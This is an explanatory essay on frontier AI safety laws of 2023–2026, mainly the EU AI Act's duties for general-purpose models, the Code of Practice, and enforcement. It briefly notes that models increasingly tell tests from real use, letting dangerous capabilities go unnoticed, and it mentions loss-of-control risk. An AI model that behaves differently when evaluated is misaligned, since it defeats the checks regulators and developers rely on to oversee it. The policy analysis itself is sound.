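# Frontier AI laws of 2023 to 2026 as safety rules made before a disaster

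## Why safety laws usually follow disasters, and what lets some come first

Frontier AI laws place safety duties on the companies developing the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois adopted such laws between 2024 and 2026. The laws aim to prevent catastrophes, such as an attack with a biological weapon made with a model's help, and legislators passed them before any AI catastrophe had happened. Safety laws seldom precede disasters. Rules on medicines, chemicals and industrial plants have mostly come after people had died or fallen ill.

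An anticipatory safety rule is a binding rule that a government adopts before the kind of disaster it targets has occurred. A reactive safety rule is one that a government adopts in response to a disaster or serious accident. The frontier laws target mass casualties and very large damage, so they can count as anticipatory even though AI had already caused smaller harms. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with more than 100 contributors, describes well-documented misuse of AI for scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery.

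### The models, the feared catastrophes and the laws

In EU law, a general-purpose AI model is one that can perform many tasks and be built into many products. The models behind well-known chatbots are examples. US state laws cover a narrower group, frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Capability is hard to write into a statute, so legislators used a proxy, training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. New York's original act applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026). California and Illinois use the same threshold to define frontier models. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, which in Illinois are those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence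 Safety Measures Act* (2026).

Training compute is a practical basis for a law because a developer can count the operations before anyone knows what the finished model can do. The law can then cover a model without proof that it is dangerous. But training compute is a crude measure of what a model can do. Bengio and colleagues report that larger training runs still produce better models, but that a growing share of the improvement comes from techniques applied after training, such as letting a model use more computing power while it works out an answer. Two models with the same training compute can therefore differ a good deal in capability.

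Three dangers dominate the debate: help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control, in which AI systems operate without anyone able to control them. The evidence for these dangers was uneven in early 2026. Bengio and colleagues note that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Companies' own security analyses also indicated that state-associated groups were using AI in cyber operations. Testing had become less reliable because models more often distinguished tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release.

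The state laws use the term catastrophic risk for the mass casualties or very large damage they target, and each statute supplies its own figures. The EU term is systemic risk, which means large-scale harm arising from the most capable general-purpose models. (In the *International AI Safety Report* the same two words cover effects on jobs and human autonomy, a different subject.)

The main dates, with China and South Korea for comparison, are these:

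- August 2023: China's interim rules for generative AI services took effect.
- August 2024: The EU's AI Act entered into force. Its duties for general-purpose models began to apply a year later.
- September 2024: California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill than the one the state later adopted.
- September 2025: Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It took effect on 1 January 2026, the first state law of its type, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).
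- December 2025: New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act on condition that legislators amend it. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, as the law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).
- January 2026: South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect.
- July 2026: Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe as the first state law to require yearly independent audits. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) dates the audit duty from 1 January 2028.

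The United Kingdom passed no frontier AI statute in this period. In Illinois, state senator Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the state's AI safety bill, said it would put safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs" (Illinois Senate Democrats, *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*).

### The reactive pattern

Safety laws usually follow disasters that political scientists call focusing events. In *After Disaster* (1997), Birkland uses the term for a sudden calamity that makes citizens and policymakers pay more attention to a problem and often press for solutions. The US drug amendments of 1962 illustrate this well, partly because their history is more complicated than people tend to remember.

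Before 1962 a manufacturer could sell a new drug in the United States if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not act within 60 days to stop it. Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on drug law in 1959, but according to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* (2012) his concerns were high prices and extravagant advertising. Meanwhile a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that pregnant women in Europe, Canada and elsewhere were taking for morning sickness. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, refused approval because the safety data were insufficient. By 1962 Americans were reading that thalidomide had left thousands of children abroad with shortened, missing or flipper-like limbs. Kefauver reintroduced his bill with provisions that the FDA had drafted to prevent a similar disaster. Both houses of Congress passed it unanimously on 2 October,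 and President Kennedy signed it eight days later. The law required manufacturers to prove through well-controlled clinical studies that a drug worked, and it barred the sale of any new drug until the FDA had approved it.

Kefauver had been working on drug law for three years when the disaster gave his effort a new purpose and a unanimous vote. This fits the conditions Birkland gives in *Lessons of Disaster* (2006) for policy change after a disaster: media attention, a problem that matters to much of the public, organised advocates, and policy ideas that already exist. Most of the harm that Congress reacted to fell outside the United States. The FDA counts 17 American births of deformed infants tied to the drug, while the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* puts the worldwide number of birth defects above ten thousand. The amendments were still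 a reactive safety rule, because they followed a disaster of exactly the kind they targeted.

Morone and Woodhouse (1988), in *Averting Catastrophe*, point out that people handle most complex problems by trial and error, adopting a policy, watching what happens, and correcting it. This works only if errors are mild enough to bear and clear information about them arrives fairly soon. Some technologies meet neither condition. A single error may affect a whole continent or do irreversible damage, and the evidence may take decades to build up, as it did for the pesticide DDT (about 25 years) and for lead and asbestos (longer). If lawmakers wait for a disaster before regulating such technologies, they accept harm that may be widespread or permanent.

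### Why early rules are hard

In 1980, the British scholar David Collingridge explained why governments find it difficult to regulate a technology early, a problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, nobody knows enough about its harms to design good controls. The harms become clear only after companies have sold products widely and people have adjusted their lives around them. By then, regulators have lost much of the power they had earlier, because firms, workers and customers with an interest in keeping things as they are resist control.

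Taken literally, the dilemma would make it impossible to regulate any new technology successfully, which is plainly false. Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks* (2016), treats it as a tension whose strength varies from case to case. He separates knowledge conditions (how well people understand a risk) from control conditions (whether anyone has the legal, political and technical means to limit it). Good conditions of one kind can make up for poor conditions of the other. A new type of engine, for example, may emit familiar pollutants that regulators already know how to limit. Rare, severe accidents in civil aviation and nuclear power are hard to predict, but they can arise only in a fairly small number of facilities or highly standardised machines, which technically competent organisations run, and almost nobody opposes strict control in principle. Scientific research is also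 a favourable setting because public funders can attach conditions to grants or impose a moratorium.

Parson is less hopeful about risks that arise through newly discovered mechanisms, or that depend mainly on how people choose to use a technology. He also lists AI, nanotechnology and synthetic biology among technologies so loosely defined that each name covers many different activities. A rule for such a technology may restrict harmless work, miss dangerous work, or stop working after a small technical change. In these cases he advises accepting some over-control at the start and building in ways to tighten or loosen the rules as knowledge improves. He admits that this shifts power from elected bodies to experts.

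Wansley argues in *Regulation of Emerging Risks* (2016) that the chance to regulate a new industry can pass quickly, rather than slowly as Collingridge described. At first the industry may consist of start-ups with no lobbyists or trade association, and a wide range of rules is politically possible. He argues that US agencies tend to waste this period because administrative law demands information they do not yet have. An agency must answer outside comments on a proposed rule, show that its benefits justify its costs, and defend its reasoning in court. It therefore postpones rules for a technology whose effects are unknown. By the time it has the evidence, the industry has grown and organised enough to be a powerful opponent.

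The window for regulation can also close once the public gets used to a technology. Wansley asks readers to imagine that mobile phones cause cancer, though he cites health authorities who find no evidence that they do. Congress could probably have restricted the phones in 1990, when there were about five million US subscribers. Today the public would object even if no company lobbied. The window can also close when opinion turns against a technology, for example after one widely reported self-driving car crash.

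Wansley concedes that he cannot prove his argument in the abstract. He relies on case studies of fracking and e-cigarettes, and his evidence for autonomous vehicles is only suggestive. He also says that his remedy, a temporary moratorium while the agency runs experiments, may be unworkable for catastrophic risks, because an experiment that might cause a catastrophe is neither feasible nor ethical. The information hurdles he describes apply to agencies. A legislature does not have to complete a cost-benefit analysis before passing a statute, although it faces the same lobbyists. His points about timing and organised interests therefore apply to frontier AI laws better than the rest of his argument does.

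Bengio and colleagues call this problem the "evidence dilemma" in AI policy. AI capabilities change fast while evidence about risk emerges slowly, so acting early can lock in measures that do not work, and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

### How the United States avoided some catastrophes

Disasters that people feared but that did not happen offer more encouraging evidence. In the 1980s Morone and Woodhouse asked why risky civilian technologies had produced no catastrophe in the United States despite dire warnings and several close calls. They considered four possible explanations: the country had been lucky; the harm was still to come, as with cancers that take decades to appear; officials had improvised well each time without learning anything general; or a deliberate process for finding and reducing risks had worked. They set out to explore the last explanation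 by studying toxic chemicals, nuclear power, recombinant DNA research, the ozone layer and the greenhouse effect.

They began with the common assumption that US regulators had done a poor job, but ended with a better opinion of them. Across the five cases, they found regulators using five strategies. Regulators put protections in place against the worst outcome, erred on the side of caution when they did not know how large a danger was, tested risks under controlled conditions where they could, learned from mishaps, and set priorities among dangers too numerous to study at once. Initial protections keep errors survivable, and regulators can then relax or tighten the rules as testing and experience reduce the uncertainty. No case showed all five strategies working together, though recombinant DNA came close. The greenhouse effect fit the pattern least. When they wrote, no nation had gone beyond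 researching it, and action would have affected activities on which rich societies depend.

Morone and Woodhouse's study shows that sensible precautions existed before any catastrophe, which refutes the view that governments can only react. It cannot show that the precautions explain the good record, because catastrophe had not occurred in any of the five cases, so there is no failed case for comparison. Parson raises the same doubt about the handling of extreme research risks: the outcome is consistent with both responsible management and a gamble that happened to succeed. Morone and Woodhouse left out military technology, deliberate harm and other countries. They also left out politics (interest groups, party line-ups, public opinion), so their book is much better at describing how regulators managed risks than at explaining why anyone gave them the authority to do so.

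### Six enablers

An enabler is a condition that helps a safety rule to be adopted before a disaster. The following six enablers come from points that Birkland, Parson, Wansley, and Morone and Woodhouse make separately, and from features of their cases.

1. Specific public warnings by insiders: people who work on the technology describe a particular danger openly, as biologists did over recombinant DNA.
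2. A vivid near miss, or a disaster in a comparable field: an event shows the public what the danger could look like, although the disaster that the rule targets has not happened.
3. Few and identifiable firms: a regulator can name every company that creates the risk and keep watch on each.
4. Low cost of compliance: companies can obey the rule without giving up their main product or much of their revenue.
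5. An existing legal model or regulator: legislators can copy a law that already works elsewhere, or extend the powers of an agency that already exists.
6. A political window: for a limited time the companies have not yet organised against regulation and the public has not come to depend on the technology.

The support for these conditions is uneven. Parson gives good reasons to think that control is easier when there are few facilities, and adds that advocates of regulation win more arguments once they can show that the controls are feasible at moderate cost. The ozone case in Morone and Woodhouse is consistent with this. The United States and a handful of other countries banned fluorocarbon gases in aerosol cans on the basis of scientific theory, without direct evidence of harm. They still allowed the same family of chemicals in refrigerators and solvents, at first because those uses seemed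 more essential. The early bans covered the uses that were easier to give up, and by the mid-1980s worldwide releases of ozone-depleting chemicals had returned to their level at the height of the controversy.

A condition that helps a safety rule come early can also work against it. A small number of firms is easy to monitor, but Wansley, drawing on the economist Mancur Olson, notes that small groups with a large stake organise more readily than a scattered public. If the firms are rich and oppose the rule, their small number helps them fight it. The six conditions are best read as making early action more likely, though it may be possible without any given one of them, and all six together may not be enough.

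### Six tests of a strong precedent

An early rule is not always a good one to imitate. A legislature can easily act ahead of harm if it asks for very little, and the temptation to do so is greater because low cost helps early rules pass. An early rule is a strong precedent if it scores high on the six tests below and a weak one if it scores low. A rule may do well on some tests and badly on others, and the tests carry no fixed weights.

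1. Did the rule precede the harm? The comparison is with the kind of disaster the rule targets, wherever in the world it happened.

2. Does the rule forbid or gate conduct, or does it only require disclosure? To gate conduct is to allow it only after some condition has been met, such as a regulator's approval. US drug law moved a long way on this test in 1962. Silence from the FDA had been enough to let a drug onto the market, and afterwards the manufacturer needed a yes.

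3. Does the rule apply where the danger arises? By 1962 the FDA had not approved thalidomide for sale, yet the Embryo Project Encyclopedia reports that about 20,000 US patients had already taken it in what amounted to an unregulated clinical trial. The agency's check came at the point of sale, and the company had already sent the drug to doctors. A rule about selling a product does little against a danger that appears during research or testing.

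4. Can outsiders check compliance? In 1982 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed that a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risk of accidental death for people living nearby. Morone and Woodhouse observe that an industry of a hundred reactors would need hundreds of years of operation to show that it met such a target, and that the calculations available in place of experience were themselves uncertain. The goal had no effect on the disputes it was supposed to settle.

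5. Are the penalties large for the firm? What counts is the size of the fine beside the company's revenue and beside what it would gain by breaking the rule. A sum that would close a small business may be a routine expense for a very large one.

6. Does the rule survive its first test and political change? A statute can stay on the books and lose its force. The Delaney Clause banned from American food any additive that causes cancer in animals, in however small an amount. As instruments improved, chemists could find traces of questionable substances in virtually all foods, and by the 1980s, according to Morone and Woodhouse, regulators rarely applied the clause. A new government can also repeal a rule, starve the agency that enforces it, or override it from a higher level, and an early rule is more exposed to this than a reactive one because its defenders have no disaster to point to.

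## The European Union's duties for general-purpose AI models

The EU's AI Act is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021 without any rules for general-purpose models. The proposal sorted AI by use. It banned a few practices, set strict requirements for high-risk uses and required transparency for some others. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, the Commission expected high-risk uses to make up no more than 5 to 15 percent of applications. A company that supplied a model for someone else's product only had to cooperate with the product's maker. The Commission was thinking mostly of models built for one job, such as classifying images, and assumed that the maker could get the necessary information from the supplier.

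### How the duties came about

A Commission proposal becomes law when the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, agree on a text. Member states chair the Council in six-month turns, and *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* (Kohn and van Neerven, 2023) traces how the Council's position shifted from one chair to the next. In 2021 Slovenia added an article that left general-purpose AI outside the Act unless someone sold or used it for a purpose the Act already covered. France then proposed duties for general-purpose AI that might end up in a high-risk product, and the Czech Republic went further. The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The text still tied the duties to high-risk uses, so a developer could avoid them by forbidding such uses in its terms.

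By January 2023 ChatGPT had more than 100 million users. Because Parliament had moved more slowly than the Council, its members had time to respond. On 14 June 2023 they voted for duties on "foundation models", then a common name for large models that can serve as the base for many products. Developers would have to look for and reduce dangers that their models could pose to people's health, safety and basic rights, the environment and democratic government. They would also have to involve independent experts and document any risks they could not remove. Developers of models that generate content would have to design them not to produce illegal material, and publish summaries of the copyrighted data they had trained on.

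The harms visible in 2023 were far from catastrophic. *Regulating Foundation Models* lists lawsuits over intellectual property and data protection, defamation claims, and a rising number of AI incidents. Respected researchers, including some who had contributed to the breakthroughs behind these models, warned of graver dangers, and research suggested that larger models could gain new abilities unpredictably. In its safety document for GPT-4, its leading model at the time, OpenAI listed the spread of conventional and unconventional weapons, cybersecurity, and risky emergent behaviour among its concerns.

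On 24 October 2023 negotiators from the three institutions moved towards a tiered scheme, with lighter duties for most foundation models and heavier ones for the most powerful, which came mainly from companies outside Europe. Parliament gave up its demand for a single set of rules covering every model. The Council wanted the Commission to define "most powerful" within 18 months of the Act's entry into force, but Parliament thought the definition important enough to settle in the Act.

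The scheme nearly collapsed two weeks later, when Germany, France and Italy turned against any binding rules for foundation models at a Council working group on 9 November. Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early. The three governments circulated a joint paper on 18 November. They argued that the risks lay in the uses of AI rather than in the technology itself, Agence Europe reported in *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. They proposed a code of conduct under which developers would publish technical data sheets on their models, with penalties only after repeated breaches.

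Kohn and van Neerven attribute the change of course to pressure from national AI companies. Aleph Alpha in Germany and Mistral in France feared that strict rules would slow them just as they were starting to catch up with American and Chinese competitors, which already had more computing power, money, data and talent. A few days before the paper appeared, Brando Benifei, one of the two members of Parliament leading on the Act, conceded that leaving the matter to later implementing rules might break the deadlock, but added that delegating it was "not the desired scenario".

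The three governments' argument about uses works well for some harms, such as discrimination by a hiring tool, which depends a good deal on how an employer sets the tool up. It works less well for an ability that comes with the model, such as skill at finding weaknesses in software. Every product built on the model may inherit that ability, and a small firm building such a product may be unable to test for it. *Regulating Foundation Models* defends the new rules on related grounds, arguing that systemic risks are by nature not confined to one use and that duties on a small number of developers help everyone who builds on their models.

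The Commission offered a compromise on 19 November that kept the tiers but softened the duties, and replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model". The final talks began on 6 December 2023, and negotiators settled the rules for models within the first 22 hours. Agence Europe judged that Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed. The codes that France, Germany and Italy had wanted remained as a way for companies to show they were meeting binding duties.

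Negotiators considered thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26 operations for the upper tier and chose 10^25. A prominent paper of July 2023 had suggested 10^26 as an example of a simple cut-off for models that might have dangerous capabilities. *Regulating Foundation Models* argues that any such number is unlikely to remain valid for long, because smaller models trained on more and better data could already outperform some larger ones. It also argues that the link between the threshold and the danger is unclear, since nobody had shown that the threshold separated models that posed systemic risks from those that did not.

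### Which models the duties cover

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model by its "significant generality" and excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines gives a rough test. A model probably qualifies if its developer used more than 10^23 operations to train it and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Training a model with one billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on a large dataset typically takes about that much computing. A model above this threshold may not qualify if it can do only one narrow task, and some models below it may qualify.

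The duties fall on the provider, the company that places a model on the EU market under its own name, wherever that company has its headquarters. Offering the model for download, offering it through a cloud service, and building it into an app all count as placing it on the market. The Commission's guidelines also count internal use, if the model is used for processes that are essential to a service for others or that affect the rights of people in the EU. In the summer of 2026, a dispute arose over how far this covers models that a laboratory has not released. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

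A company that adapts another company's model becomes a provider only if its changes use more than one third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, far more than ordinary fine-tuning (further training for a particular job) uses. A company that crosses the threshold has to document only its changes and the new training data.

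The Act's upper tier covers models with systemic risk. A systemic risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities and has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Under *Article 51* in the European Commission's edition of the Act, a model belongs in this tier if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 operations in total.

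A developer can estimate this figure by multiplying the speed of its computers by the training time. A cluster that performs 10^18 useful operations per second would pass 10^25 after 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. It would pass the lower mark of 10^23 in about 28 hours. The Commission can change the threshold as technology changes by adopting a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, without reopening the statute.

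*Article 52*, in the European Commission's edition, requires a provider to report its own model within two weeks of the day the model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities, or of the day the provider knows that it will. The second deadline can start before the model exists. *Recital 112*, part of the Act's explanatory text and reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, notes that training takes considerable planning, including allocating computing resources in advance. A company that has set aside enough computers for a run of 10^25 operations therefore knows that its model will meet the condition.

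With its notification, the provider may argue that its model is an exception, for example because it performs well below the most advanced models despite the computing used to train it. The provider must prove its case, and the Commission must reject arguments that lack sufficient support. If the Commission rejects the argument, the provider owes the upper-tier duties from the moment the model crossed the threshold. If the Commission accepts it, the duties end when the provider learns of the decision. *Regulating Foundation Models* suggests that negotiators allowed such rebuttals because so little was known about the risks specific to these models.

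The Commission can also place a model in the upper tier if its training compute is below the threshold. It can act on its own initiative or after a formal alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts that the Act created. The Commission lists criteria that include test results, the number of users, and the model's access to tools. According to another Commission page, a model's level of autonomy can be decisive, so this route is important for AI agents, which carry out actions as well as produce text. A provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission's discretion partly answers the objection that compute is a poor measure of danger, provided it has people who can spot a dangerous model among the many below the threshold.

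### What every provider owes

Most of the duties for all general-purpose models concern information. Under *Article 53* in the European Commission's edition, a provider has to:

- keep technical documentation on the model, including how it trained and tested the model and what the tests found, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own legal duties;
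- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respect for rights holders who have opted out of having their work mined for data;
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

Providers based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. Providers that release a model under a free and open licence and make its parameters and architecture public are exempt from this requirement and from the two documentation duties. They must still follow the rules on copyright and the training summary. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, because open release does not make a highly capable model less dangerous and the developer cannot take back copies that others have downloaded.

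These four duties help product makers, copyright holders and regulators learn about a model, but none requires a provider to make its model safer. The law depends almost entirely on the upper tier to protect against catastrophic harm.

### The extra duties for models with systemic risk

*Article 55* adds four duties that go beyond documentation. A provider must evaluate its model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harmful things. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they arise from developing, selling or using the model. It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. It must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack, since a thief who copied the model's parameters could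 run it without the developer's safeguards.

The duty to mitigate is the strongest of the four, because a company can break it even if it is completely open about what it does. But the article sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk, and it does not require the Commission to approve a model before release. A provider notifies the Commission, carries out its own assessment and then decides whether to release the model. In this respect the Act is weaker than the US drug law of 1962, under which a manufacturer had to wait for the regulator's approval.

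General wording is also hard to enforce. Two companies could say in good faith that they had used state-of-the-art tests and mitigated the risks, yet mean very different things. The Act deals with this through European technical standards, which will give companies that follow them a legal presumption of compliance. Until those standards exist, companies can rely on a code of practice.

### What the Code of Practice adds

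The Commission published the Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. Independent experts drafted its three chapters, which cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to companies with models in the upper tier. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University called this chapter the clearest statement to date of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

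The central requirement of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is a Safety and Security Framework, in which a company explains how it will assess and limit systemic risk. The company must sort risks into tiers, explain which tiers it considers acceptable and why, and outline the safeguards each tier would require. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has already reached. This estimate can give the AI Office advance warning of a dangerous capability, but its accuracy depends on the company's judgement.

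The deadlines for these promises are tied to the development of each model. A signatory must confirm its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. It must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. If a signatory commits on 1 March to a training run that will pass 10^25 operations, for example, it must notify the Commission by 15 March. It must confirm its framework within four weeks of that notification, perhaps months before the run ends.

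Before release, the company must carry out a full risk assessment. For biological weapons, for instance, it might start by identifying the risk and writing scenarios of how someone could misuse the model. It would then gather evidence from the scientific literature, past incidents and similar models, test its own model, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. It would compare the result with the tiers in its framework and, if the risk was unacceptable, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The Code also lists specified systemic risks that every signatory must examine.

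Companies also run lighter tests throughout development and after release, at trigger points they choose in advance, such as a certain amount of training compute or a wider group of users. They must review the whole framework at least once a year after release, and sooner if they have reason to think it is no longer adequate. A serious incident or near miss involving a similar model is one such reason, even if another company developed that model. The Code thus requires companies to learn from one another's mishaps, one of the strategies that Morone and Woodhouse found in the regulation of older technologies.

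Signatories to the Code agree to set up a system for recording relevant information before an incident occurs, because that information may otherwise be scattered or overwritten by the time a company notices a problem. Reporting an incident does not count as an admission of wrongdoing.

Unlike Article 55, the Code includes a recognisable check before release. However, the company itself writes the criteria for acceptable risk and decides whether its model meets them. The AI Office can read and challenge those criteria, but the Code sets no common limit by which an outsider could judge a particular risk too high.

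### Who signed, and what signing changes

By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list also included Aleph Alpha and Mistral, whose worries had helped turn their governments against binding rules in 2023. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show by other means that it complies with the transparency and copyright duties.

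Meta declined to sign the EU code of practice, as Bertuzzi reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025). It was still not among the signatories in September 2026, and neither were the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

Providers must meet the duties in Articles 53 and 55 whether or not they sign the Code, which is voluntary. A provider that does not sign has to persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate. A signatory can instead point to the Code, which the Commission and the AI Board (a body of member-state representatives) have accepted as an adequate tool for showing compliance. However, the Code states that following it does not conclusively prove compliance. Only following a European standard creates a legal presumption of compliance.

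Signing the Code also has practical advantages. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the Code, signatories are trusted more because they are open about how they comply. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) notes that companies outside the Code can expect more frequent and more detailed requests for information. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. The AI Office promised that, in the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith.

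The arrangement gives companies a reason to join, and its technical document can change faster than a statute. But companies can decline the most concrete safety requirements in EU law. Because Meta refused, the Commission must judge, case by case, whether other measures achieve what Article 55 requires.

### The powers in force since August 2026

The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

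The Commission can begin by requesting the documentation that providers must keep and any further information it needs to judge compliance (*Article 91*, European Commission edition). The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

If the documents are not enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can test the model itself or have independent experts do it. The European Commission's edition of *Article 92* mentions access to the source code. The Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the detailed procedures, also allows access to the model's parameters, the computers that run it, and everything the provider's own employees can reach. The Commission can make the provider switch off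 logging so that the company cannot watch the evaluators. This precaution is useful because a company that knew the tests could train its next model to pass them.

*Article 93* lets the European Commission request that a provider comply with its duties, mitigate a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. A provider may instead offer commitments during talks with the AI Office, and the Commission can make these binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle an investigation by promising to change their behaviour.

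The article is drafted a little oddly. The clause on compliance mentions Articles 53 and 54, which contain the duties for all providers, but omits Article 55. Before the Commission can request mitigation of a systemic risk, it must have carried out an evaluation that raised "serious and substantiated concern". On a plain reading, then, the Commission must do more before requesting that a provider make a powerful model safer than before requesting that it fix the model's documentation. The Commission can still fine a provider for breaching Article 55, and the clause on restriction and withdrawal requires only that the measure be necessary and appropriate.

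The implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. It can keep a model off the market based on a preliminary (prima facie) finding that the provider has broken the Act. This power comes closer to requiring permission before release than anything in Article 55. But the Commission still has to act to stop a release, whereas a licensing system would bar the company from releasing a model until it was approved.

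Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *Article 101* in the European Commission's edition. The fixed amount is the ceiling for firms with turnover below €500 million, and the percentage applies to larger ones. Christoph puts the maximum for a company the size of Alphabet, Google's parent, at more than €9 billion. He describes a lower ceiling of 1 percent for companies that withhold information or refuse access, but Article 101 contains no such tier, so refusing evaluators access can bring the same maximum fine as any other breach.

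A fine of 3 percent would be serious but survivable for the largest developers. It is below the maximum under the EU's data protection law (4 percent) and its law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act (6 percent). The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and give it at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Losing access to the European market might well do more harm than the fine to a company that earns a large part of its income there.

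### Who does the enforcing

On its page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice. In the year before August 2026, the AI Office had received information from providers and discussed with them how to improve their risk assessments, and the Commission says this important part of its work would not change that month. Formal powers are for cases where such talks are not enough.

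This approach has some merit, because nobody has much experience of regulating these models and companies may explain their methods more freely in a discussion than under threat of a fine. But the dialogues may yield only vague assurances, and Christoph warns that providers would then conclude that the Office is reluctant to confront them. He points to the Digital Services Act, under which the Commission opened proceedings against the social network X within months of the duties taking effect. None of the early cases led to a fine in the first year, but platforms that might have treated the law as a formality changed their behaviour.

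Staffing is the most obvious weakness. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers took effect, as Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). According to Christoph, the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. He notes that the team behind the Digital Services Act was larger and could draw on years of competition enforcement.

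Outside experts can fill part of the gap. The Scientific Panel has 60 members, and the AI Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser. The European Commission, in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), also announced a secure channel for whistleblowers and another for businesses that build on general-purpose models and suspect a provider of breaking the rules. However, few people can evaluate a frontier model, and many of them have probably worked for the companies that develop such models. The Commission must check an expert's contracts with providers over at least the previous 12 months, which protects independence but further reduces the number of eligible experts.

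The Commission investigates and fines providers of general-purpose models directly, so a developer cannot pick a lenient country as its regulator. By contrast, national authorities enforce the EU's data protection law, and Christoph observes that some have been criticized for thin resources and uneven application. But if the small AI Office team in Brussels falls behind on general-purpose models, no other authority can step in.

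### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, before the enforcement powers began, the Commission proposed the first serious revision of the Act as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. It argued that companies and authorities were not ready for the rules on high-risk AI systems because the technical standards and other support were late. The version that became law in 2026 postponed those rules to 2 December 2027 for uses in sensitive areas such as employment and law enforcement, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

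It also gave providers of existing systems until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content. New bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual imagery or child sexual abuse material took effect the same day, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

The Omnibus did not change the duties for general-purpose models. The Commission's edition of the Act, which marks every change the Omnibus made, shows none in the articles on classification, notification, documentation, investigation or fines. WSGR Data Advisor, published by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, confirms that enforcement still starts on 2 August 2026. The main argument for delay, that standards were missing, was also weaker for these models. They lacked standards too, but the Code of Practice had given providers a way to comply since July 2025, and most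 of the leading companies had signed it.

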